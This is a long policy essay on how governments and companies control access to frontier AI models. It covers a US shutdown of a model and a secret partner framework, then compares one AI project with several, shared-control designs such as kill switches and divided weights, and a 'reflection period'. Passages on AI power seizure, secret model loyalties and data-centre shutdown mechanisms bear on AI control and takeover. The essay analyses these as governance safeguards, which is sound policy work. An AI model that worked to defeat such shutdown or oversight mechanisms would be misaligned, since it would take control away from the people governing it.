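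By September, trusted-partner status was possibly among the most sought-after memberships in corporate America, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. Nobody had published the criteria or the partners' names. On 1 September, Protect Democracy sued four government offices under the Freedom of Information Act, which entitles the public to official records unless an exemption applies. The group asked for the framework, its legal basis and the identity of the partners.

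TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* quotes a White House spokesperson defending the secrecy: "Just because things are unclassified, that doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them." Later in the month the government handed over 132 pages, which Marcus (2026) says revealed very little, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In early November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy over the records but then declined to produce the key ones.

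Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal, dated 30 October. The government withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 records, nearly all emails, told AI companies which partners had clearance for early access to a model. The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and would reveal confidential customer lists. This was a considerable change from September, when its spokesperson had defended withholding unclassified material.

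Cairncross, whose office handled the lists, left his post on 19 November, according to *Sean Cairncross out as national cyber director* (Otto, 2026). The administration has a separate agreement with six large technology companies. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor the safety of their models, and that committees of their boards would aim to review compliance by the end of January. CNA's report on the announcement, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, does not mention who may use a model or how officials choose partners.

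### Voluntary in law, licensing in practice

*The Many Open Questions* (2026), Adam Conner's October article for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Two legal instruments work together to produce it. The June order can't compel anyone, and a mandatory licence would need a law from Congress. Export controls can compel, and although officials had used them against only one developer, every other developer then knew what could happen to a model the government disliked. Ramkumar reports that industry executives considered it risky to skip the review, particularly if somebody raised a safety concern afterwards. The law firm HSF Kramer also questions how voluntary a review can be after what happened to Anthropic.

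The description fits some developers better than others. Nvidia or a small start-up can publish an open-weight model without asking anyone, and a company that skips the review breaks no law. In practice, though, Anthropic, OpenAI and probably Google are almost in the position of firms that need a permit, but without the published requirements, decision deadline and right to challenge a refusal that usually come with one.

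There is little evidence that officials have used this position to block releases since July. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, Altman called the process "productive", and the company released the model widely despite having rated it "Critical" for hacking. The published record is consistent with the reviewers being reasonable, but also with their being lenient towards a company on good terms with the White House.

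### Six tests for a gatekeeper

Anyone who controls access to an important technology should publish their criteria, have legal authority, give reasons, hear appeals, let restrictions expire, and accept independent review. Such demands have precedent. In 1965 the US Supreme Court required Maryland's film censors to decide quickly, go to court if they wanted to ban a film, and carry the burden of proof there. A model that can take over a company's network is more dangerous than a film, which may justify restricting access before making the case for it, but whoever restricts access still needs to make that case.

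**Public criteria.** The government has a fair case for keeping its hacking test secret, since a developer could otherwise tune a model to stay just below the threshold. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that any threshold should only be a first screen, followed by further tests that can be updated. The government has less reason to hide its criteria for choosing partners. Publishing how many people a water company must serve to qualify would help companies decide whether to apply, and would be of almost no use to a hacker. By October Anthropic had published such criteria for its own programme.

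**Legal authority.** The June letter had a plausible but untested basis in statute. The framework's legal basis is unclear. When asked for records on its legal authority, the government listed only one document, a draft of the executive order from May, and withheld it.

Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The public saw the letter only because Bloomberg obtained it four days later, and learned the government's side largely from officials speaking to reporters. Protecting secret intelligence can justify saying little in public, but it is a poor reason to say so little to the company that has to repair the safeguards.

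No outsider knows of a way to appeal these decisions, and an organisation that officials leave off the list may never find out why. On 3 August, five Democratic senators asked who decides, whether independent experts take part, and how a developer can contest a decision or fix the problem behind it, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They would accept a classified annex as long as the main answer was public.

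The order does better on expiry, because it limits the government's own early access to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners. But it sets no limit on how long those partners may then have the model before everyone else. GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5 spent only short periods at this partner stage, but a less friendly or more frightened administration could leave a model there for years without violating the order.

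**Independent review.** The NSA's director makes the main technical decision after consulting other officials, nearly all of them in security posts. The civilian testers had to stop publishing. CBS News reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release a review's results or even disclose that it took place. The auditors in the December agreement might improve safety inside the companies, but the companies will hire them, and they have no announced role in checking officials' decisions.

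The government therefore did reasonably well on legal authority in June, partly met the test of expiry, and failed the other four tests. Officials deserve some allowance because they built the arrangement in two months under real pressure. That excuse was weaker by the end of October, when they had a finished seven-page document and still fought to keep all of it secret.

### Fast to close, slow to reopen

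The shutdown showed that a government can recall a closed model worldwide in an evening. That ability would have been very valuable if Fable had been helping someone plan a massacre. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, while reopening took about 18 days.

The delay came partly from the lack of any option between doing nothing and a shutdown. Martijn Rasser argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) that the country has no standard way to evaluate such a risk and no proportionate remedies. Officials could have asked Anthropic to block one type of request, to require identification for work on software flaws, or to send such work to an older model while engineers examined the jailbreak. They might have tried, since they claimed to have spent hours pleading with the company, but they could not order any of these measures under export law. As a result,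 defenders lost a tool for repairing software, and attackers could still use all the other models they had been using.

### Users without a vote

The order applied in full to foreigners, with no exception for allied governments or for the institutions abroad that Glasswing had just admitted. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, judged that the decision had hurt cyber defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. A hospital in Lyon that had built its defences on Fable now had a reason to prefer a weaker Chinese model it could download and keep.

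Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, argued in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate concern or a disproportionate response, but was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, since Americans lost access as well. But the motive matters less to foreign customers than the US government's demonstrated ability to cut them off. Unlike Americans, they have no vote against the people who made the decision and no senator to write to, so they can only hope that their own government has influence in Washington. In October it was still unclear whether the framework allowed developers to share new models with other governments, which Conner lists among the questions that secrecy had left open.

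### What changed when officials joined the choice

Officials can weigh things a company can't or won't. They have intelligence about who is planning attacks, they have no product to sell, and they are supposed to protect people who will never be customers of any AI company. These are good reasons for a public role, and Anthropic accepted them. Two days before the order, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Even on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

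But companies always had some say in who got access. The government said it withheld the emails because it had drawn the trusted partners from customer lists that developers submitted. A hospital therefore had to be on a company's list and then satisfy an official. Requiring both approvals makes it harder for either side to admit an unsuitable partner alone. However, it doesn't help a defender whom the company never proposed, and it lets each side blame the other for a refusal.

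The executive branch also uses these models. On 5 June Trump directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced ones broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Together with the 30-day review, this gives the president's subordinates the strongest hacking tools before the public has them, and the order reserves no equivalent access for Congress or the courts. Nothing published suggests that anyone has abused this access. But such an imbalance could help a leader who wanted to seize power, and the officials who benefit from it also help decide who else gets access.

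Congress could keep the speed of the June order and add the missing protections. American judges already examine secret evidence before they approve surveillance of suspected spies. A law could let officials suspend a model within hours, as they did in June, but end the suspension after two weeks unless such a judge had heard both sides and extended it. To extend the June suspension, the government would have had to defend Amazon's findings before a judge by 26 June.

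## Should the most capable AI be built by one project or several?

When the US government shut down Fable in June, security experts could challenge the government's reasons because they could compare Fable with models from rival companies. If a single organisation built all the most capable AI, outsiders would have nothing equally strong to compare it with.

Some people want a single project. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* reports that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and that in 2025 the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI is a weapon that should not be left to "oligarchs". R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that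 every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety.

### What merging would change

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if all Western work on AGI moved into one project. The most obvious effect would be less racing. Companies that expect a rival to overtake them have a reason to rush their safety tests, and a merger would remove most of that pressure. It would also remove some useful competition, since rivals look for flaws in each other's products and publish safety research to look more responsible. A law could slow several companies down without merging them.

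Pooling American chips in a single project might lengthen the US lead over China and leave more time to pause for safety work. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A US government that had merged the country's AI companies to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause at the crucial moment.

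Fewer projects also means fewer places where a leak can start. Suppose, with invented figures, that five projects each have an independent 5% chance per year of losing their weights to thieves. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

If the five projects merged and nothing else changed, the risk of theft would fall to 5%. But thieves would then concentrate on a single target, and if that pushed the risk back to 23%, the merger would achieve nothing. A merged project could spend more on security and get more government help, but it might also have as many employees and buildings as the five it replaced. Forethought thinks merging would probably do more to stop terrorists than to stop China, which could mount a serious attack and would have a stronger motive to do so after a merger. The government could also protect several separate companies, or require them to protect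 themselves.

The clearest drawback of merging AI projects is that fewer people could check the leading developer. Rival developers have the expertise to detect a secret loyalty in a competitor's model and a commercial reason to expose it. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best models, whereas a single project could keep them to itself. A single project would probably also work more closely with the government, so each would be less able to restrain the other.

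### The case for a monopoly

The best argument for a single holder starts from the possibility that attack takes far fewer resources than defence. A defender has to prepare for every plausible weapon, because an attacker needs only one that works. A country ready for one pandemic may not be able to handle two at once, and a missile interceptor can cost more than the extra missile that defeats it. AI may also discover new weapons for which no defence exists.

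If AI can help people build weapons that have no defence, the only protection is to stop others from getting that capability. As in Toner's uranium comparison, this becomes harder and more intrusive every year, so someone has to act while only a few organisations have enough chips. Whoever acts would need AI strong enough to find hidden projects and to make sure that the models everyone else uses can't help with such weapons. If two projects had this AI, each would have to trust the other never to leak it or strike first.

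Supporters can add that if AI makes the world enormously rich, the holder would need to be only slightly generous to give everyone a good life. In an extreme example from *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025), an owner of 1,000 galaxies who gave away 0.1% of them could provide every living person with ten solar systems. Bostrom warns that such wealth might never come and that people might behave differently after so great a change.

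*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports part of the argument. It predicts that some weapons, including biological ones, will be much easier to make than to defend against. It rates the risk of misuse as low if the US government races ahead with a national project and high if companies develop AI under light regulation. But it also rates the national project's risks of war, loss of control over the AI, and lock-in as high. It favours building the capacity to halt AI development worldwide.

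The argument for a single project has a serious gap. It assumes that attack beats defence, but in that case nobody could defend themselves against the project that holds the most capable AI, and its monopoly would be impossible to check. People might live well under it, but they would not be free, because the holder could withdraw whatever it gave them.

The argument also depends on a worldwide monopoly, which merging the American companies would not create. Chinese developers would continue, and open-weight models would still be a few months behind. To complete the monopoly, the United States would have to reach an agreement with China or use force, and force could cause the war that the monopoly is supposed to prevent.

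Finally, the argument justifies withholding only the dangerous capability. Several developers could refuse to help people make pathogens while competing in everything else. This would be less secure than a perfect monopoly, because any of them might leak or cheat, but it would not give one organisation the best AI for strategy, persuasion and research.

Forethought's best guess, held with little confidence, is that a single Western project would be worse overall than several because it would concentrate power. This view could be wrong if the government can't secure several companies, if regulation can't restrain their racing, or if AI itself is much more dangerous than Forethought believes. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone with a much higher estimate could reasonably accept more concentration to get more time.

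Forethought disputes the view that the expense of training makes a single project inevitable. It argues that the market can support at least two developers if AI earns more than twice what it costs to train. A government could limit the leading developer's advantage by making it sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell rivals the weights of models that took a tenth as much effective compute to train.

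### One government or a few companies

A single national project could have strong internal checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether the US government should create one, but describes how to make it safer. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse the training of each new model. Both technical staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Employees could object anonymously through a representative who would argue their case. The team that measured risks would be separate from the one that managed them. The project would also have a plan in case someone inside it tried to seize power.

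These checks would have to work against the government that ran the project. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent, because even Vice President Harry Truman did not know about it until Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. Nuclear command is another, since an American president can order a nuclear launch alone. A national AI project could end up under similar personal control. Bostrom points out that even if the project stayed democratic, it would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States.

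Having a few regulated companies build the most capable AI is closer to the present arrangement. The government can suspend a model, companies can challenge the government in court, and each company can test its rivals' products. The weaknesses are racing between companies and leaks. Forethought suggests that companies could be required to get a central body's approval before training any significantly more capable model. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column, proposes that each company spend at least 75% of its computing power on serving users instead of improving its own AI, and that outside evaluators verify this. Plan A would also keep many companies under one regime. Such rules can slow the leader without removing its competitors, but they need a regulator that the companies can't capture and that doesn't favour its friends, and the secrecy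 around the American framework is a poor start towards that.

### The atomic plan of 1946

People have tried before to centralise control of a dangerous technology without concentrating power. In March 1946 the US government published the Acheson-Lilienthal report, named after Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who led the panel that wrote it. The panel, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, doubted that inspectors could enforce a ban on atomic bombs while each country ran its own nuclear plants, because the same plants could serve both peaceful and military purposes.

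The report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Countries could do safer work, such as medical research, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because a country that enriched uranium by itself would be breaking the rules whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants around the world, so that if a country seized the plants on its territory, others would still have theirs and would have time to respond.

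The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. He added punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the veto would stay. The Soviet Union had no bomb yet. Under Baruch's plan it would have had to open its territory to inspectors and give up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs and knew how to make them. It would also have lost its veto in a body where America's friends had most of the votes. In December ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet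 Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

Stalin might have refused any offer, since his scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. But the American terms would have been hard for any rival to accept, because they required the weaker side to take its irreversible steps first and to trust a majority it could not influence. China would face the same problem if it stopped training frontier models in return for a minority vote in an American-led project.

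The comparison with AI fails in other ways. In 1946 one government had the bomb, and there was no nuclear power industry to take over. Today several companies have frontier models, their closest rivals are months behind, and hundreds of millions of people already use the products. A thief can also copy a model's weights, unlike a uranium plant, and the owner may not notice because the originals are still there. Safe work is also harder to separate from dangerous work, because the same model can help both a drug developer and a poisoner.

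The most important difference is that an authority with the only frontier AI could use it for policing, propaganda and strategy. The atomic authority would have run mines and factories, and its expertise would not have helped it much to govern a country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI then improved fast enough. A modern version of the plan would therefore need much stronger protection against the authority itself.

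### Four ways to share control

Four proposals are meant to provide such protection. Belfield (2024) makes the first in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes the second, an "Intelsat for AGI" modelled on an organisation that ran communications satellites. The third is Bostrom's open global investment. The fourth, from *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), is a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources that are too small to stay at the frontier alone.

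| | Who owns it | Who votes | Who can use the models | What restrains the strongest member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-led allied partnership | The US, allied governments and companies | Probably no formal votes; the US decides after consulting | Users in member countries | Allies can withdraw chips, money and staff |
| Intelsat for AGI | Mostly member countries; companies can buy shares | Countries, by share; the US has 52% | Members, and other countries that stop frontier training | Two-thirds rules, kill switches, divided weights |
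| Open global investment | Shareholders around the world | Shareholders, with more votes for some share classes | The company's customers, if the host government allows it | Property law, foreign investors, assets abroad |
| Bridge-power partnership | Member countries, on terms they would agree | Left to the founders | Probably members, under licence | No member is as dominant as the US |

**The allied partnership**, the last of Belfield's four institutions, would gradually replace competing developers, because manufacturers would sell it the best chips first and perhaps eventually sell them to nobody else. The first three institutions could work with several competing developers. National regulators would assess large training projects in advance and could refuse to let a company release a model. An International AI Agency would monitor the regulators, as the International Atomic Energy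 Agency monitors nuclear safeguards. A Secure Chips Agreement, comparable to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would allow advanced chips only into countries with certified regulation.

Members of the partnership could use its models through a central service, or the partnership could send the weights to licensed operators in each country, much as a central plant sends uranium fuel to power stations. Belfield ranks the partnership above private and national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility.

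The main check on a joint project between the United States and its allies is the allies' threat to leave. The Netherlands makes essential machines for producing chips, and Taiwan makes the chips, so allies would have considerable power at the start. That power would shrink once the chips were running in American data centres under American guards. An ally that left then would lose its access, and the United States would keep the model. The allies could still learn about large training projects and warn others, which would make a secret plan harder, but that is a much weaker check than being able to stop it.

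**Intelsat for AGI.** The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964, and its satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) reports that each member's votes depended on how much it used the system. The United States started with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5% under the interim agreement, but 14 kinds of important decision also needed 12.5% from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5%, so if they voted with the United States, Europe could only delay the decision. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

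MacAskill's version would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that followed the rules, and further members and companies could buy the remaining 23%. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and members would ban frontier training anywhere else. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

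The consent of the founders is essential, because the share of votes may not restrain the United States at all. Companies could own shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, and the project counted only the remaining 77%, the American share of the votes would be:

52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%

That is just over two-thirds. The main proposal would still require the United States to get the support of five of the other eight founders, but the draft treaty published with it requires only two-thirds of the votes. This small drafting difference could remove the main limit on American power.

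The physical checks matter more if a member stops obeying the rules. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for all the centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the whole. MacAskill adds that this must be technically feasible. That is a serious condition, because the project has to decrypt a model in some form to run it, and whoever controls the machines might then copy it or disable the kill switch.

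Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes share control of a valuable technology. But the United States expected its technical lead in satellites to shrink, so it gave up little by agreeing to lose influence later. It might expect its lead in AI to grow. AI might also help one member overpower the rest, which satellites could not do.

**Open global investment.** Bostrom proposes that AGI be developed by one or more companies whose shares people and governments anywhere could buy, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them. Foreign governments and wealthy investors would then have a reason to protect the project instead of sabotaging it. Bostrom calculates that world share ownership is very unequal, but slightly less so than a project controlled only by Americans. On the Gini index, where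 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, he puts share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92 and the American project at 0.96.

However, ownership need not mean control, because some shares can carry more votes than others. In Bostrom's example, the three classes of shares carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If 1% of the shares were in the top class and the rest in the bottom one, the holders of that 1% would have about 91% of the votes. He says the numbers are only illustrations and that voting rights should be widely spread. A real company would need to write a wide spread of voting rights into its charter.

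The promise not to nationalise protects investors from a greedy government, but it could also protect a dangerous company from a legitimate one. The government could still block a product or stop the development of stronger models, so it would need to be able to enforce such an order. Bostrom's best safeguard, which could be useful in any of these designs, is to have data centres run only while they keep receiving signed messages from enough countries. In his example, any two-thirds of the countries could stop the machines together, but no country could do so alone. The host couldn't prevent a shutdown by intercepting a command, because none would be needed, though with enough time it might still replace the hardware.

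**The bridge powers.** Abecassis and colleagues warn that countries outside the United States and China risk either depending on foreign AI that its owners can cut off or falling behind without it. They want these countries to share chips, data and researchers in a joint project. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in these countries. They would let the project's founders choose the voting rules and decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. They argue that members with different interests would struggle to agree to withhold a model from everyone else.

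The strongest threat to this partnership would come from the United States. In October 2025, the other G7 countries had the equivalent of about 79,000 advanced chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. Most of the chips come from American companies, so the US government could restrict the supply.

### Competing blocs

European governments have started something similar, though much smaller. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a non-profit laboratory that a public consortium will own. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the countries expect the first phase to bring in more than €1 billion in money, computing time and other support. They are considering 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. That is about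 1% of the American total from a year earlier. They haven't decided whether others will be free to use the resulting models. Work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

At the same summit, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The June shutdown was a recent example for Europeans. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match the United States and China on its own, but that middle powers can keep some independence by working together.

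A third bloc would give other countries a supplier that neither Washington nor Beijing could easily switch off, and experts able to examine the claims of both leading blocs. It would also add another set of weights to steal and another government that might neglect safety. If the blocs came to see AI as decisive for their survival, they might sabotage each other's projects or go to war.

The danger a third bloc adds depends on what it builds. A model six months behind the leaders puts little pressure on them to race, but could still keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign supplier cut them off. The bridge powers could therefore get much of the independence they want without trying to overtake the leaders. They would still have to protect the weights, because a model six months behind may still be capable enough to help a terrorist.

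### Which parts to centralise

The Acheson-Lilienthal panel wanted to centralise only the dangerous activities. The closest equivalent today would be to keep several developers but give a common body control over a few tasks, such as approving the largest training projects and testing whether models could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Its staff would need access to the models, but they would not need the right to sell them, use them for government work or build their own. If the body became corrupt, it could still approve a dangerous model or leak what it learned, but it could not govern using AI that nobody else had.

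Forethought describes a more centralised version, in which a single project would only train the basic model and test its safety. It would then have to share models close to its best with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would reduce duplication and give the public more choice. But the project would still get each model first, and Forethought doubts that any rule could constrain it once it had enormous power.

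On present evidence, several regulated developers are better than a single project. Rivalry between the companies is dangerous, but governments have barely tried to regulate it, and merging the companies would remove a check on power that would be very hard to rebuild. There would be good reason to reconsider if frontier weights were repeatedly stolen despite serious government protection, or if there were strong evidence that a single leak could let a small group kill millions before anyone could respond. In that case an international project would be safer than a national one, provided its members had working keys and off-switches before the first training run. If the strongest member only promised to hand them over later, the others would have to rely on that promise, an arrangement like the one the Soviet Union refused in 1946.

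## What would a reflection period be for, and how could it begin and end?

A reflection period would postpone choices that nobody can undo, such as giving AI systems permanent command of an army or claiming most of the Solar System's resources. Whoever builds the most capable AI may be able to make such choices. Access restrictions and defences address the problem of surviving dangerous inventions, which Bostrom describes in his vulnerable world hypothesis. Reflection is for deciding what humanity should do if it survives, and it can't start without some protection from catastrophe.

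### The long reflection

The idea comes from two philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord describes three stages. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and other permanent catastrophes to a low level and keeps it there. Then, in what he calls the long reflection, it spends a long time debating what is worth aiming for. It waits until after that debate to take steps that could permanently set its course, such as spreading through the galaxy or redesigning human biology.

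MacAskill argues for waiting on the grounds that people in the past held terrible moral beliefs with great confidence. His example, quoted in Felix Stocker's critical essay *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), is Aristotle, who defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious. People today are probably making equally bad mistakes, which an irreversible choice could make permanent. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, which is a short time if humanity lasts for billions of years.

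Estimates of how long reflection would take have since fallen a long way. In *How long is the long reflection?*, Torges (2026) has the impression that some thinkers now take weeks or months seriously, because AI could do so much of the thinking. He objects that AI can help people discover facts faster, but people change what they value at a human pace. For example, an AI might calculate in an afternoon how two hostile countries would gain from sharing the Moon, but their citizens might need years of peaceful contact before they wanted to share it.

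Ord meant the reflection to happen before anyone built superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans in every field. He says this in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an essay by the computer engineer Wei Dai. Society would meanwhile use narrower, safer tools, ideally for thousands of years. Even Plan A, an ambitious current proposal, would delay superintelligence by only about a decade.

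When a reflection period begins determines who has to cooperate. Developers would have to hold back if it began before superintelligence. If it began afterwards, whoever controlled the superintelligence would have to let everyone else take part, despite perhaps no longer needing anyone's consent.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now uses a broader concept, "viatopia", which *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026) defines as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. The long reflection is one form it could take, but a viatopia might not need to last long. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground to see more, even though they don't yet know where to go.

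His precise definition uses expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. A "best feasible" future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. A society with a 60% chance of such a future and a 40% chance of a worthless one would qualify. If the worthless future were instead as bad as the best feasible one is good, the expected value would fall to 20% of the best feasible future's, and the society would not qualify.

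Some of the conditions on MacAskill's provisional list are useful whatever people want: material abundance, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. Others help a society choose its direction. Such a society would keep many futures open, encourage people to reflect on their values, and organise debates so that better arguments win over time. It would also make decisions in ways that help people realise what they value, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements.

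David Mathers, commenting on the essay, pointed out that it doesn't mention concentrated power or wealth. This is a serious gap, because a dictator could provide abundance, science, peace and safety, and would gladly make the arrangements hard to overturn. MacAskill does list how widely power is spread, and who has it, among the key questions about viatopia in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. Widely spread power should also be a condition of viatopia, since people can't debate freely if a ruler can punish them for disagreeing.

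Mathers also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia would be any better at describing a viatopia. The best answer is that people with opposite ideals can still agree on wanting to avoid a plague or a war. But they agree much less about what counts as a better argument.

### From one month to many

Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* describes how temporary power could become permanent. Suppose the leaders of a world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. Each period gives them the means to secure a longer one, so they don't need a plan for permanent rule at the start. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

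Whether such a regime lasts forever depends on whether its hold on power keeps getting stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that it has a 10% chance of falling in each period. It then has a 73% chance of surviving the first three periods, or 70 years, but it will fall eventually. If the risk instead halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the regime has about an 81% chance of never falling. The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the means to rule forever.

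The same process could help people reflect. The leading country in AI might pause frontier development for a month. By the end, its leaders might see that they needed another month, and later several more, making each decision with newer evidence and better AI advice. Or, once human-level AI reliably did what people intended, the leading country could invite every other country to a one-month constitutional convention. The delegates might adopt a constitution that lasted only a year and then renegotiate it.

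A month is much easier to agree on than a century, but it is very little time. If delegates from the 193 members of the United Nations met for eight hours a day for 30 days, each country would have about 75 minutes to speak. The delegates might agree on how to continue the discussion, but they would be very unlikely to agree on how to divide the Solar System.

A country that pauses alone also has to stop before its rivals catch up. If it is L months ahead and its rivals progress at r times their previous pace, a complete pause of m months leaves it with a lead of:

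L − r × m

If the leader is six months ahead and pauses for one month, it keeps a five-month lead as long as its rivals don't speed up. They would catch up after a six-month pause, or after three months if they doubled their pace. Recent estimates put the best Chinese models two to nine months behind the best public American ones, so the United States could pause alone for a few months at most before it needed China to join.

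Forethought argued in October 2026 that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power for AI, which would let it slow down without losing its lead. This is a better argument for slowing down than for stopping, because chips help to keep a lead only if somebody uses them. Still, a country with many more chips might be able to regain some lost ground after a short pause.

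### Choices that cannot wait

People would have to make some choices before they had finished reflecting. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while people think and hold meetings no faster than before. They compare this to living through the last hundred years while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum.

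MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some problems can't wait for superintelligence to solve them, though many people who expect it think the only urgent task is to make it do what people intend. Somebody could seize power with weaker AI first, and the superintelligence would then work for them. Treaties and institutions also take years to negotiate, and early rules can last a long time. The last major agreement on outer space has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments are likely to make new agreements on it by around 2027.

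Another reason is that rivals are most willing to share power while neither knows who will win. Suppose, as an illustration, that two countries are competing for all future resources, and that four times as many resources are worth only twice as much to each. A guaranteed share s is then worth √s, and a chance p of getting everything is worth p. A country prefers the guaranteed share if:

s > p²

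If the leading country has an 80% chance of winning, it should accept any share above 64%. The other country has a 20% chance and should accept anything above 4%. A deal that gave the leader 80% and its rival 20% would therefore suit both better than a race. Once the leader has won, it has no selfish reason to accept less than everything. The countries therefore have to agree to share power at the start of a reflection period, even though how to share it would be an obvious subject to reflect on.

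### Which decisions to put off

A general freeze on change would be intolerable. The economist Robin Hanson argues that ordinary local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that prevented only nuclear wars and pandemics. Ord calls this a straw man, because he would delay only radical technologies and choices. A workable list of technologies and choices to delay could be short.

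| Put off | Allowed in the meantime |
|---|---|
| Permanent claims to resources in space, and probes that settle other stars | Satellites, scientific missions, mining under temporary permits |
| Permanent powers for any person, party, company or AI | Emergency powers that expire on a fixed date |
| Giving AI control of armies, courts or governments without a way for people to overrule it | AI that gives advice or does work people can stop and take back |
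| Treaties or automatic enforcement systems with no way out | Agreements that members can amend or leave |
| Votes for AI systems that can copy themselves | Research on whether AI can suffer, and precautions in case it can |

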